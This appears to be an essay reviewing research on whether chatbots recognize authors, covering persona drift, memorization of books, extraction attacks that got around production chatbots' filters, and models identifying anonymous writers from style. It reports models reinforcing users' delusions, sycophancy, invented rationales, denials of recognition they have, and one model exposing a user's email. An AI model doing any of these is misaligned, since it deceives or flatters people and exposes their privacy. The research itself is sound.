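On this account, a recognized author gets whichever character best fits the scene, and the scene includes the topic as well as the author's identity. A man who spends two days asking a machine whether it is conscious has set up a situation familiar from science fiction, and a machine that wonders aloud about its inner life is a natural character for it. Claude might have played that character for anyone who asked the same questions. The 20-questions example also suggests a simple check for authors. If Anna has the chatbot generate its verdict on her column ten times, and four of the replies are that it is brilliant and six that it is muddled, the first verdict she saw deserves little weight.

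Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models. Post-training greatly narrows the choice of character. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, the characters it can write as. Each post-training example then acts as evidence about one of them, the Assistant. If the example shows a patient answer to a rude question, versions of the Assistant that would answer patiently become more probable and the others become less so.

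Marks and colleagues support this with some odd experimental results. In one, Betley and others trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, giving the number of US states as 38. Apparently the model had learned what kind of person uses those names and what else such a person believes. The hypothesis depends on this kind of inference from wording to opinions. But the model was trained to use the archaic names in its own answers, so the result doesn't show that a user's prose would have the same effect during a chat.

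The persona selection model makes the fairly modest prediction that the Assistant will still do the answering when it recognizes an author, and will treat the author's identity as a fact about the situation, much as a human editor would. An editor who recognized Dawkins would mention his earlier books and skip the explanation of natural selection. She might also be more polite or more nervous than usual, but she would have no particular reason to start writing like him.

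### How firmly post-training holds the assistant in place

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant persona inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles and recorded its average internal activity in each. The main direction of variation ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as consultant and reviewer, and the default assistant was near the consultant end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default assistant's activity and the average for the other roles.

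The axis seems to come largely from pretraining. When the researchers pushed the internal activity of two base models toward the assistant end, the models increasingly wrote as supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants. If the assistant is partly based on such people, some of its warmth toward authors may be the same warmth a coach would show any client.

The researchers also simulated long conversations, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to their default during coding and writing help, but drifted from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Requests to write in a specific voice also caused drift, while requests to edit a text did not. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona.

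If Claude behaves like the smaller models Lu and colleagues tested, the two parts of Dawkins's conversation should have had different effects. Feedback on a novel is writing help, so the ordinary assistant probably gave it. Asking Claude what it is like to be Claude is very close to the questions that caused drift. An unusual persona therefore seems less likely to have appeared in the discussion of his novel, although that discussion was what first moved him. This is a guess, since Lu and colleagues didn't test Claude.

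Lu and colleagues also infer that a reply's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message, which complicates the idea that a user slowly draws a chatbot into a new character. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but it poorly predicted how far that reply would move from the previous one. A user who went back to asking about commas after an hour of discussing metaphysics would probably get the ordinary assistant back.

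### Whether a fixed assistant can still move toward its user

A serious objection is that if post-training produces one stable assistant, it should be the same for everybody, and recognizing a famous user should not make it more like them. Kang and colleagues come close to this position when they argue that post-training makes the personality part of the hidden author state largely independent of the context, so that the context affects only things like goals.

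Their experiments compare seven base models with post-trained versions of the same models. Each model received real conversations and wrote the human's next message. On a scale where 1 means messages are statistically indistinguishable from human ones, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of conversations, and the post-trained models scored substantially lower. In one travel-planning conversation, the assistant first asked how the user was doing. The real user answered, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks", and the base model wrote something similar. The post-trained model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating, because the researchers had listed this among the user's preferences.

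This is good evidence that post-trained models are bad at sounding like their users when asked to. It is less direct evidence about how an assistant answers different users, because the experiments didn't measure that or test whether the assistant's opinions change with the user.

Some other evidence suggests that the assistant is less fixed than the objection requires. The persona selection model explicitly allows for a range of assistants after post-training, and the conversation still influences which one appears. Lu and colleagues observed such shifts. But a model that leaves its default persona doesn't necessarily move toward the user. The far end of their axis includes personas such as hermits and ghosts, and steering two of the models to the extreme produced mystical, theatrical prose unlike most public figures' writing. Their case studies are closer to what the hypothesis predicts,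 because some of the models that drifted reinforced a user's delusional beliefs. The users in those cases were researchers or AI models playing a part, so fame doesn't explain the drift.

A stable personality is also compatible with changing opinions. A dinner guest who always avoids arguments might agree with one person that rent control is a disaster, and then with a tenants' organizer that it is long overdue. Post-training could produce an assistant like this without any drift between personas. Lu and colleagues found that in ordinary chats, the directions that distinguish personas accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' internal activity. They think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. Replies could therefore change considerably to match the user while the persona stays the same.

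As a thought experiment, Marks and colleagues also consider a mechanism that would choose a persona to suit the user. If a company trained a model to keep people engaged, the model might learn to select whichever persona was most engaging, even if none of the personas had that aim. It might play a devoted reader for a novelist and a worthy opponent for a polemicist. This would apply to unknown users as well, since a model can usually infer from a few messages what somebody enjoys.

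The objection therefore doesn't prove that the assistant can't move toward its user. However, the agreeable guest and the engaging persona are both versions of ordinary sycophancy, which doesn't require recognizing the user. An agreeable assistant can follow an unknown user only on opinions the user has stated or hinted at. If it recognizes the user as a particular author, it could also follow opinions it learned in training, even if they never came up in the chat.

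This leads to a prediction specific to the hypothesis. Suppose Anna has also written for years in favor of school vouchers. She shows the model her rent control column, says nothing about schools, and then asks what it thinks of vouchers. A second columnist, who does not appear in the training data, does the same with an equally good column against rent control. If both get a favorable answer, the model may be inferring support for vouchers from opposition to rent control, or it may favor vouchers regardless of who asks. If only Anna gets a favorable answer, and the difference holds up over many such pairs, recognition is the better explanation, because that result would require the model to have retained what she wrote about schools.

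## How much of a prominent author's work a model retains

A model can follow an author's unstated opinions only if it learned them in training. Researchers test what a model has learned by seeing what text it can reproduce, because nobody can tell by looking at the numbers inside it. They have mostly tested books, especially novels, because authors are suing AI companies over copyright. There is less evidence about columnists and bloggers.

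### Measuring memorization

The standard test asks a model to complete a passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran it on 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. Starting at every tenth character of a book, they took a stretch of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

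$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A model's chance of reproducing a 50-token passage is the product of 50 probabilities, which is tiny unless nearly every token is close to certain. If a model gives each token a 90% chance, it will reproduce the passage about once in 200 tries. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if the chance of reproducing it was at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token.

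A threshold of one chance in a thousand is stricter than it may sound. In the same test on a novel published after the models' training, the most likely passage had a chance of about 1 in 10 quadrillion, excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

Chatbot companies often hide the probabilities their models assign to words, so Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 by having them guess missing names. From each of 571 works of fiction they took 100 short passages containing one character's name and no other names, masked the name, and asked the model to supply it. One of the researchers tried this without outside help and got every answer wrong, so a model that does well must have retained something of the book.

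The third method takes text a model has written and searches a large collection of web pages for matching strings. It shows what a model reproduces in ordinary use, whereas the other two show what a model can reproduce when someone tries to extract memorized text.

### Repetition

Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that the share of passages a model can complete grows log-linearly with the number of copies in the training data, so each tenfold increase in copies adds about the same amount. If going from 10 copies to 100 lets a model complete another 15 passages in every hundred, going from 100 to 1,000 should add roughly 15 more. The share also grew log-linearly with the size of the model and the length of the opening it received. In other models, they found the same effect of size, but the effect of repetition was less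 consistent because of quirks in the training data.

Those models are now very old, but the basic result has lasted. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the link between repetition and extraction the most widely corroborated finding in this research, and adds that larger models memorize text after fewer repetitions.

Repetition here means copies of the same passage, not the total amount an author has written. Suppose a blogger has two million words online, with no copies, and a poet has 2,000 words of verse that appear on 1,000 sites. They take up equal room in the training data. The model can probably recite the poet's verse, but it was trained on far more of what the blogger thinks. Developers who remove duplicates reduce the amount of the poet's text in the data but not the blogger's.

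### Which books models know by heart

In Chang and colleagues' guessing game, GPT-4 supplied the right name for 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first *Harry Potter* book and 57% from *1984*. Most books scored far lower. The average was 24% for novels published before 1923 and about the same for science fiction and fantasy, but 3.3% for bestsellers and 1.7% for novels by Black authors. Literary prestige apparently helped very little, since Pulitzer nominees averaged 2.6%.

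Books whose text appears more often on the web tended to score higher. The correlation between a book's score and the number of Google results for ten-word strings from it was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Strings from *Harry Potter* returned 3,074 results on average, those from *The Hunger Games* 92, and those from *A Game of Thrones* 41. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both the web copies and the memorization. For books in copyright, many of the matching pages were reviews, quizzes and study guides, so a model can learn an author's sentences from pages that quote them.

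Cooper and colleagues found the same unevenness in newer models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. But it had memorized about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and it regenerated almost the entire novel when given only the first few characters of the opening sentence. It had memorized under 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data.

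Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by the journalist Ta-Nehisi Coates, but how much it memorized varied across his books. A model may also be able to complete passages that the author was only quoting. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete four short stretches of the same Coates book, all of them famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

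Models also tend to retain an author's well-known lines better. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines widely quoted online. How much of the rest of the novel a model could complete depended heavily on how much text it received. Llama 3.1 70B could complete about 12.5% of the book from 50-token openings, but nearly 80% from 800-token openings. An author who pastes a long extract from a published book into a chat may therefore elicit much more of the book than one who pastes a short quotation.

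These were base models. Companies post-train commercial chatbots and add filters to stop them from reciting books. Even so, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. We can't use these figures to rank how much each model memorized, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

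*Harry Potter* was again an extreme case. Most attempts on books in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text, and the method failed on all four chatbots for *The Duchess War*, a historical romance by Courtney Milan. The books tested were mostly ones that Llama was already known to have memorized heavily, so recovery would probably be lower for a typical published author. All four models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may retain more.

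### What turns up in ordinary replies

Language models repeat some text from the web even when nobody asks them to recite it. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave models everyday requests, such as writing a tutorial, a letter or a film review, and searched ten terabytes of web text for matches. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that appear word for word online. People writing on similar tasks matched less of the web text, except when they plagiarized.

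Fifty characters is only about nine words, and many of the matches were stock phrases. Only about 2.5% of replies contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Overlap also varied widely by type of writing. Encyclopedia-style articles had an average overlap of over 27%, while half of the stories written for prompts from a fiction forum had none.

Aerni and colleagues didn't measure whose words the models repeated. In their example of a tutorial about changing a tire, the matching phrases come from two different websites. So we can't infer much from the 15% figure about how often a well-known essayist would get their own sentences back.

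In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a text could be assembled from snippets in some 900 million web documents. They excluded copies and quotations of the text itself so that a famous novel wouldn't match itself. Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher for originality than language models. Post-training on human ratings lowered the models' scores by 30.1% on average, perhaps because it trained them to use phrasing that raters like. If so, post-training moves a chatbot's wording toward common phrases and away from any one author's.

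### Text, facts and arguments

A model might retain facts about an author, or the gist of their arguments, without retaining the text, just as someone can know a writer's work well without being able to recite any of it.

Models seem to recall facts more easily about familiar works. Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to estimate when a 250-word passage was first published. Its average error was 0.6 years for the best-memorized tenth of the books and 14.5 years for the least-memorized tenth. It may have recognized the famous books and recalled their dates.

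A model can learn such facts without any of the author's own text. Toro Isaza and Kopp (2025), in *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models*, point out that Wikipedia, reviews and criticism are enough to make a model aware of an author. They asked four models for book recommendations in many different ways and got 30,302 answers naming 1,347 authors. The average author received 22.5 mentions, but the median was 4, so a few authors received most of them. *Pride and Prejudice* was the top title for all four models. These counts measure which authors the models recommend, but a model may know plenty about authors it rarely recommends.

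A model's grasp of an author's arguments is harder to measure, and none of these studies measured it. The nearest evidence comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1. They recovered no long passage, but in the samples they printed, the model told much the same story in its own words, with the right characters, monsters and setting. The nonfiction equivalent would be a model that can restate the argument of *The Selfish Gene* without reproducing any of its sentences, and a completion test would give that model a score of zero.

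In a conversation, a model would draw mostly on facts and arguments it remembers. Dawkins would surely have noticed if Claude had quoted paragraphs from his own books, but he could easily have missed his own reasoning in new words. Extraction studies can't detect this kind of memory, which matters most for the hypothesis, so their results are only a rough guide to it.

Chang and colleagues found that well-known books influenced GPT-4's answers about other people's books. When it guessed a character's name wrongly, it was about four times as likely to choose a name typical of books it had memorized well as one typical of books it barely knew. But this result covers only characters' names, and the effect would apply to everyone who used the model, whether or not they had written one of the famous books.

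### How well fame predicts what a model knows

The hypothesis starts from an author's share of the training data, but nobody seems to have published a ranking of living authors by word count in an open collection. The string counts by Chang and colleagues come close, but they cover individual novels. Any author's share would be tiny. A blogger with three million tokens in a collection of ten trillion would be overrepresented, but would still account for only about one token in 3.3 million.

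A person's fame is only a rough guide to how much a model has retained about them. *Who's in the weights?*, a small web experiment, had 13 models rate how sure they were that they knew each of 291 people, from household names to the very obscure. Confidence rose loosely with a person's monthly Wikipedia views. Among people whom hardly anyone looks up, it was surprisingly high for some and very low for others.

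Models' average confidence ranged from about 18 to about 90 out of 100, although a typical pair of models ranked people fairly similarly (a correlation of about 0.65). Athletes scored lower than other groups of similar fame. This may be because models learn more about people who write, or whom others write about at length, but the experiment didn't test this. It also measured confidence rather than accuracy, and a model can confidently confuse a person with someone else who has the same name.

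So an author can't infer from their fame, or from one chatbot's ignorance, how much another chatbot knows about them.

### Writing to be in the training data

Some writers are trying to increase how much models retain of their work. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern says he would pay to have his website included in training data. He also publishes heavily documented code so that models will better suit his own uses.

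Gwern reports that current models already contain a "Gwern" persona. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a 2024 conversation, he describes it as a mentor or old wizard who sometimes turns up in chats with models such as Claude 3 and urges people to write. This is close to the role he would like to play for his readers, many of whom, he fears, see him as either a guru or a devil. So at least one author prefers a model's picture of him to the picture some of his readers have. But the persona appears to other users too, so its existence doesn't show that models treat Gwern himself differently.

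Janus, who proposed the simulator idea, traces the persona to early essays on GPT-3, written when Gwern, their author, was one of the few people asking what it is like to be a language model. If Janus is right, a modest amount of writing can have a large effect on a model when almost nobody else has written about the subject.

According to The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, the economist Tyler Cowen says he writes for AI because he wants more influence, wants to teach models about things he cares about, and thinks it is probably a writer's best chance at intellectual immortality. He advises writers to record what upsets them and what they treasure, so that future AI versions of them will be more lifelike. The article expresses doubt that the influence will last. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told the magazine that writers may be left with a "rather uninspiring amount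 of influence" if smarter systems rely less on human text.

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that when he asks GPT about a question that interests him, it sometimes refers him to one of his own old posts, though he hasn't tried to make this happen. He would be pleased if it sent the next thousand people there too, but he expects models to review the evidence just as well themselves within a few years. If GPT had not named the post, he might have found the answer unusually sensible and not realized that it came from his own writing.

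He is more skeptical about changing what models believe. If a model averages over everything people have written about religion, his essay is "a drop in the ocean". If a much smarter model can reason its way to an answer, his essay is unnecessary. His writing would matter only in a case between these two, and he doubts that any theory of AI motivation predicts such a case. Success would also make him uneasy, because he isn't sure that his tastes should bind people in the year 3000. The blogger Sean Goedecke agrees that writing to shape the personality of future AIs is pointless. Goedecke writes for models so that they can pass his ideas on to more human readers.

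### From an author's text to an author's views

A model can retain a text without agreeing with it. Llama 3.1 70B memorized almost all of *1984*, including the Party's slogans and O'Brien's speeches in defense of torture. It can continue those speeches as accurately as the passages in which Winston Smith despises the Party, so its memorization of the book doesn't determine which side it would take in a conversation. Nor would memorizing an opinionated columnist's archive make a model take the columnist's side, since the archive will quote opponents at length and the training data will also include their replies.

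Knowing that Anna opposes rent control helps a model predict her columns. Pretraining gives it no comparable reason to oppose rent control when a stranger asks, because thousands of other people have written about the subject and many of them disagree with her. Her writing should influence the model's default answer most on narrow questions that almost nobody else has written about, such as a single town's housing ordinance. In 2023, Chang and colleagues wrote that any account of how the values in memorized books affect a model's behavior could only be speculative.

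The results of Cooper and colleagues suggest a way to test whether models that memorize more of an author's text also agree more with the author's views. Models of similar size retain very different amounts of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's novel *The Alchemist*, and Qwen 2.5 72B about 6%. If memorization does increase agreement, Llama should agree more readily than Qwen with the novel's idea that the universe helps people who follow their dreams. A difference on one book would be weak evidence, because the two models also differ in their other training data and their post-training. But the 200 books in the study include works of argument and advice, such as *On Liberty*, *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People* and *Blink*. A researcher could take a larger set of such books and test whether the gap in retention between two models predicts the gap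 in their agreement with the author.

Nobody seems to have run this comparison. If it showed no relation, that would be evidence against the idea that a model picks up an author's opinions by memorizing their text. Reviews and summaries could still have had an influence, since both models could have learned Coelho's message from them equally well.

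## Whether a model can tell who wrote a text

A model that has retained what Anna wrote about school vouchers can't use it to please her unless it identifies her. If she doesn't give her name, it can only identify her from her prose. Stylometry, the study of writers' measurable habits, identifies an author by comparing a disputed text with texts whose authors are known. A chatbot isn't given any texts for comparison, so it has to produce a name from what it retained in training.

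### Piper's five texts

Piper, a journalist who writes for the online magazine The Argument, tests new models by pasting in her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 became the first model to get all of them right, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). She reported these answers:

| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
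|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a column on a TV series (125 words) | correct | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | correct | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | correct | correct | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | correct | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay | correct | correct | not reported |

The column was about *Servant of the People*, the Ukrainian comedy that starred Volodymyr Zelensky, which narrows the possible authors to people who write about politics. The subjects of the other texts make their identification harder to explain. The progress report discusses a student's writing about Pokémon. The woman who wrote these texts had never published a film review, and she considered her 15-year-old application essay embarrassingly bad. A week earlier, the previous version of Claude had firmly attributed the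 film review to Elizabeth Sandifer.

None of these texts was public, so Claude couldn't have memorized them, and the precautions she took make account information an unlikely explanation too.

Claude's wrong guesses about Piper's lesser-known friends were surprisingly close. For the private chat message, they included Piper herself and another close friend of the writer from the same channel. For other passages, Claude named more mutual friends. Piper thinks people pick up habits of phrasing from their social circle. If she is right, a model could identify a writer's circle without knowing who the writer is.

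### Other writers who tried it

The Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle fed Claude shorter and shorter passages of her own unpublished work. To identify her, it needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she began almost 20 years ago and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel. For the eulogy she gave for her mother, with some revealing details removed, as few as 124 words were enough, according to Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?*. The eulogy figure depended on which passage she used, and as the best of several attempts it is probably lower than a typical result. Both she and Piper found that Claude needed more text to recognize them in fiction, where a columnist has less occasion to write as she does in her columns.

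In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet. He gave Opus 4.7 two newly written paragraphs about a move in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject on which he had published perhaps three passing comments, and it reliably named him. It did not name him from his introduction to the paragraphs alone. He considers this a pure test of style, but the model could still learn from the introduction that the writer experiments with chatbots, which rules out most people who do jiu-jitsu.

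He tried again after Anthropic released the next model, Opus 4.8. It refused much more often, and when it did guess, it never named him. Opus 4.8 identified another blogger, who has more writing online, from 500 words of a forthcoming post, but not from a different text that Opus 4.7 had recognized. Anthropic may have trained the newer model not to identify people, or the model may have been worse at it, and people outside the company can't easily tell which.

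### Larger tests of newer models

Models released since then can recognize many authors. The best evidence is in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), for which Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues collected 18,677 texts that were either private or newer than 22 September 2026. They asked each model to name the author of one text at a time, without web search or a list of candidates. Of the texts, 15,136 were anonymous reviews that researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the reviewer for 55% of these, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Gemini 4 Argon, 22% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% for the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

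The models did worse on other kinds of text. Fable 5.2 identified the author of 32% of new short stories and novel excerpts, and the exact username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Opus 5.5 identified 20% and 17%, respectively.

Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study, named 29% of the story authors and 26% of the Reddit users at least once. Someone who had read only the bloggers' accounts would probably have guessed much higher, so these figures help correct for selective reporting.

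Desai and colleagues ran nearly all of these tests through the API because, in an early run through Claude Code, the model quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written.

### Guesses that favor famous people

In theory, when a text gives a model little evidence of who wrote it, the model should lean toward authors who take up a lot of its training data. The wrong guesses in Piper's tests look like this. ChatGPT seems to have picked well-known writers who suited the subject, proposing Yglesias for a political column, deBoer for a text about education and Parker, a successful fantasy novelist, for a fantasy novel.

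Järviniemi provides better evidence in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* because he ran the same inputs many times. He is a Finnish researcher who posts on LessWrong, a forum for bloggers who call themselves rationalists. He gave the model two short messages he had sent to friends, translated from Finnish. In 30 runs it named him 12 times, gave his surname with the wrong first name once, and named Kaj Sotala 17 times. Sotala is another Finn on LessWrong, and Järviniemi thinks he is more familiar to the model. With only one of the messages, in the original Finnish, Sotala's total rose to 23 and Järviniemi's fell to 4. A bias toward the better-known man would produce this shift, since a shorter text contains less evidence against the model's first guess, but the change of language may also have mattered.

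He also tried a single sentence with almost no content, about a topic that had come up in a discussion with his mother. When Opus 4.7 named someone specific, its most common answer seemed to be Scott Alexander. If Alexander had written that sentence and run the test himself, he would have seen his own name and might well have found it uncanny.

A correct guess is therefore weaker evidence when the author is famous. To judge it, we would need to know how often the model gives the same name to texts by other people. Suppose a model names a columnist for 90 of 100 of her own drafts. If it also names her for 30 of 100 drafts by other writers in her circle, it is only three times as likely to name her when she is the author. If it names her for just one of those 100 drafts, it is 90 times as likely. Piper didn't report how often the model named her for other people's texts, but the messages from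 her friend show that the rate wasn't zero.

The newest models seem to make few confident mistakes of this kind. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was 25% or more. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more.

The request can also reveal the author. One reader of Piper's article pointed out that asking Claude to guess authors is an unusual habit of hers, so a model with that habit in its training data might guess her name first. This could explain why she turned up among the guesses for her friend's messages, but not why McArdle and Stevens got their own names. Desai and colleagues used almost the same request for thousands of authors, so its wording couldn't have favored each of them.

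### Topic, names and style

A model can also identify an author from the subject, without recognizing anything about the prose. To measure how much this helps, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 recent papers on language technology and asked who works on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases, and in 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named one in 76%. The subject therefore accounted for much of its success with papers, but for very little with published peer reviews. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer in 2% of cases from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and in 28% from the review itself.

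Names inside a text can also reveal who wrote it. Researchers often cite their own work when they review someone else's, and Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of the reviews with such citations, compared with 17% of the others.

In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) tested how well models can identify a writer without such clues. They trained models to attribute passages of 20 to 50 words to one of 27 novelists from the 19th and early 20th centuries, and held back one novel by each. On the held-back novels, the two largest models were right about 24% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Masking proper nouns lowered their accuracy only slightly. Shuffling the words lowered it far more, so the models had learned something about how these novelists build sentences.

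There is other evidence that grammar alone can identify people. Stafford (2026) reports in *Back-to-basics approach can match or outperform AI in language analysis* that LambdaG, a method that uses patterns of grammar and sentence construction, matched or beat leading AI systems on most test collections. Järviniemi found a hint of the same thing when he cut a 500-word text of his own from the end until Opus 4.7 stopped recognizing him. Removing one sentence took the model from 6 correct answers in 12 to none. That sentence was an awkwardly built remark about his motives, with hardly any information about its subject.

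Models rely on style and content to different degrees for different authors. Desai and colleagues had Gemini reword texts to disguise the style while keeping the meaning. On a set of private peer reviews, this cut Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying the author from 41% to about 16%. But for 34 stories by very familiar authors, it still identified who wrote 27 or 28, down from 32. What happens in a story is apparently almost enough to identify an author that familiar.

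A chatbot that can search the web has another way to identify people. *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a study in which Lermen and others built agents that infer from a handful of comments where a person lives, what they do and what interests them, then search for a match online. The method works with tens of thousands of candidates. It relies on personal details more than writing style, and it doesn't depend on how much of the person's writing is in the training data.

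The blog post *Truesight* describes the evidence on author recognition as mostly anecdotal. It proposes a benchmark, TruesightBench, to separate these explanations, though none of it had been built when the post was written. Volunteers with no public writing would produce short texts from standard prompts, so that everyone wrote about the same subjects. Published authors would form a separate group, to show how much memorization helps. The benchmark would test models on several versions of each text, such as ones with names masked, punctuation standardized or sentences reworded, and compare their scores with those of ordinary stylometry and human judges.

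Desai and colleagues have since supplied part of this, with private texts and reworded versions. But their reviewers wrote about their own specialties, so a shared set of subjects would still be useful. The proposal asks models to choose from a list instead of asking the open question "who is this?" A model talking with a public figure has no such list, and having one makes the task easier. Giving Fable 5.2 the names of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy on 2,000 of the conference reviews from 55% to 76%.

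### What models say about their guesses

The reasons models gave Piper were often nonsense. Claude supported its answer about the film review by saying that effective altruists, members of a charitable movement she writes about, famously love the film *To Be or Not to Be*, which she doubts. ChatGPT told her that the application essay was clearly the work of someone who would later explain complex policy ideas for a living. She thinks the models respond to tics in the prose that they can't describe, then invent the kind of deduction a human detective would give.

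The facts that newer models cite to explain their guesses are more often true. Desai and colleagues used Gemini with Google search to check 5,414 factual claims from models' explanations of their guesses about conference reviewers, and it found support for 96% of them. But a true claim may not be the reason for the guess. A model might correctly mention that a reviewer works on a certain kind of algorithm when it had identified him by how he phrases objections.

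Models also sometimes don't name an author they could identify. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues asked through Claude Code, but for only 14 when they asked through the programming interface. The model's training was the same both times, so a refusal is weak evidence about what it could infer. *Truesight* therefore recommends measuring the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed set of answers, where possible, instead of relying on it to give an answer. A chatbot's denial that it recognizes an author is also weak evidence, since Stevens reports that Claude says it doesn't know who he is even though it can name him from his prose.

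### How much public writing it takes

Recognition rises steeply with the amount an author has published where the model could have read it. Desai and colleagues counted how much each Reddit user had posted in the same forum over the year to May 2026, then tested the models on comments from that autumn:

| Posts and comments in that forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 correct | Opus 5.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
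| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

A model could not have reached these figures by always guessing the most active person in a forum, because the comments came from 870 people, who contributed fewer than 1.5 each on average. Few of these people are famous in the usual sense. Someone who has answered programming questions under a pseudonym for years may be easier for a model to recognize than a celebrity who has never written anything.

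The pattern is even sharper among fiction writers. Fable 5.2 named the author of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of stories by writers without a profile there. The number of ratings measures how widely authors are read rather than how much they have written, so the difference may partly reflect what other people have written about them.

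Hicke and Mimno offer some evidence that a model's ability to recognize a writer depends more on how much of the writer's text it has seen than on the writer's fame. Before they trained it, a small Llama model named the author of 88% of passages by Charles Dickens and 1.3% of passages by Marie Corelli, a bestselling Victorian novelist whom few people read now. The model had probably memorized much of Dickens, so the 88% overstates how well it knew his style. Its accuracy across authors had a correlation of 0.65 with the length of their Wikipedia pages, a rough measure of fame. After they trained it on the same number of sentences by each author, its accuracy on Corelli rose to 62% and the correlation disappeared.

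Publication and citation counts are poor predictors of whether a model will recognize an individual's writing. Among the conference reviewers, how often Fable 5.2 recognized a person had a correlation of only 0.13 with their number of published papers and 0.11 with their number of citations. Asking the model how well it knew a person's name predicted recognition much better. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated as unknown, and 76% of those by people it gave the highest rating. An author can therefore predict reasonably well whether a model will recognize their prose by asking it, in a separate chat, what it knows about them.

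Piper goes further and concludes that Claude recognizes who it is talking to within a few substantive exchanges. Her tests can't establish this, because she asked for a name each time, which people who want feedback on a draft don't do. Some recognition clearly depends on longer reasoning. With accounts it was only slightly familiar with, Fable 5.2 identified 8% of comments when Desai and colleagues let it reason briefly and 38% when it reasoned at length. With accounts it was very familiar with, the figures were 88% and 89%. If models also recognize authors without being asked, they should do so most readily for those with a great deal of public writing.

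## How well models imitate an author's style

A model that has recognized Anna could reply in something like her voice only if it is able to imitate her style. Most experiments test this ability by prompting a model to imitate an author and measuring how close the imitation comes to the author's real writing. The results depend a good deal on the measure used.

### Scoring an imitation

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models imitate 400 ordinary people who had written emails, news articles, forum posts or blogs. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and had to write that text. A classifier, which is a program that learns to tell one author's texts from other people's, then compared the result with the original. An imitation counts as a success if the classifier attributes it to the author.

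For news articles, the classifier attributed 95% to 97% of the imitations to the original's author. But when four of the models received the summary and no sample of the journalist's writing, the figure was still 93% or 94%. Those articles could match the originals only in their subject and in general newspaper style. A classifier can therefore attribute an imitation to the original's author because of its topic, even if it doesn't capture the author's own style.

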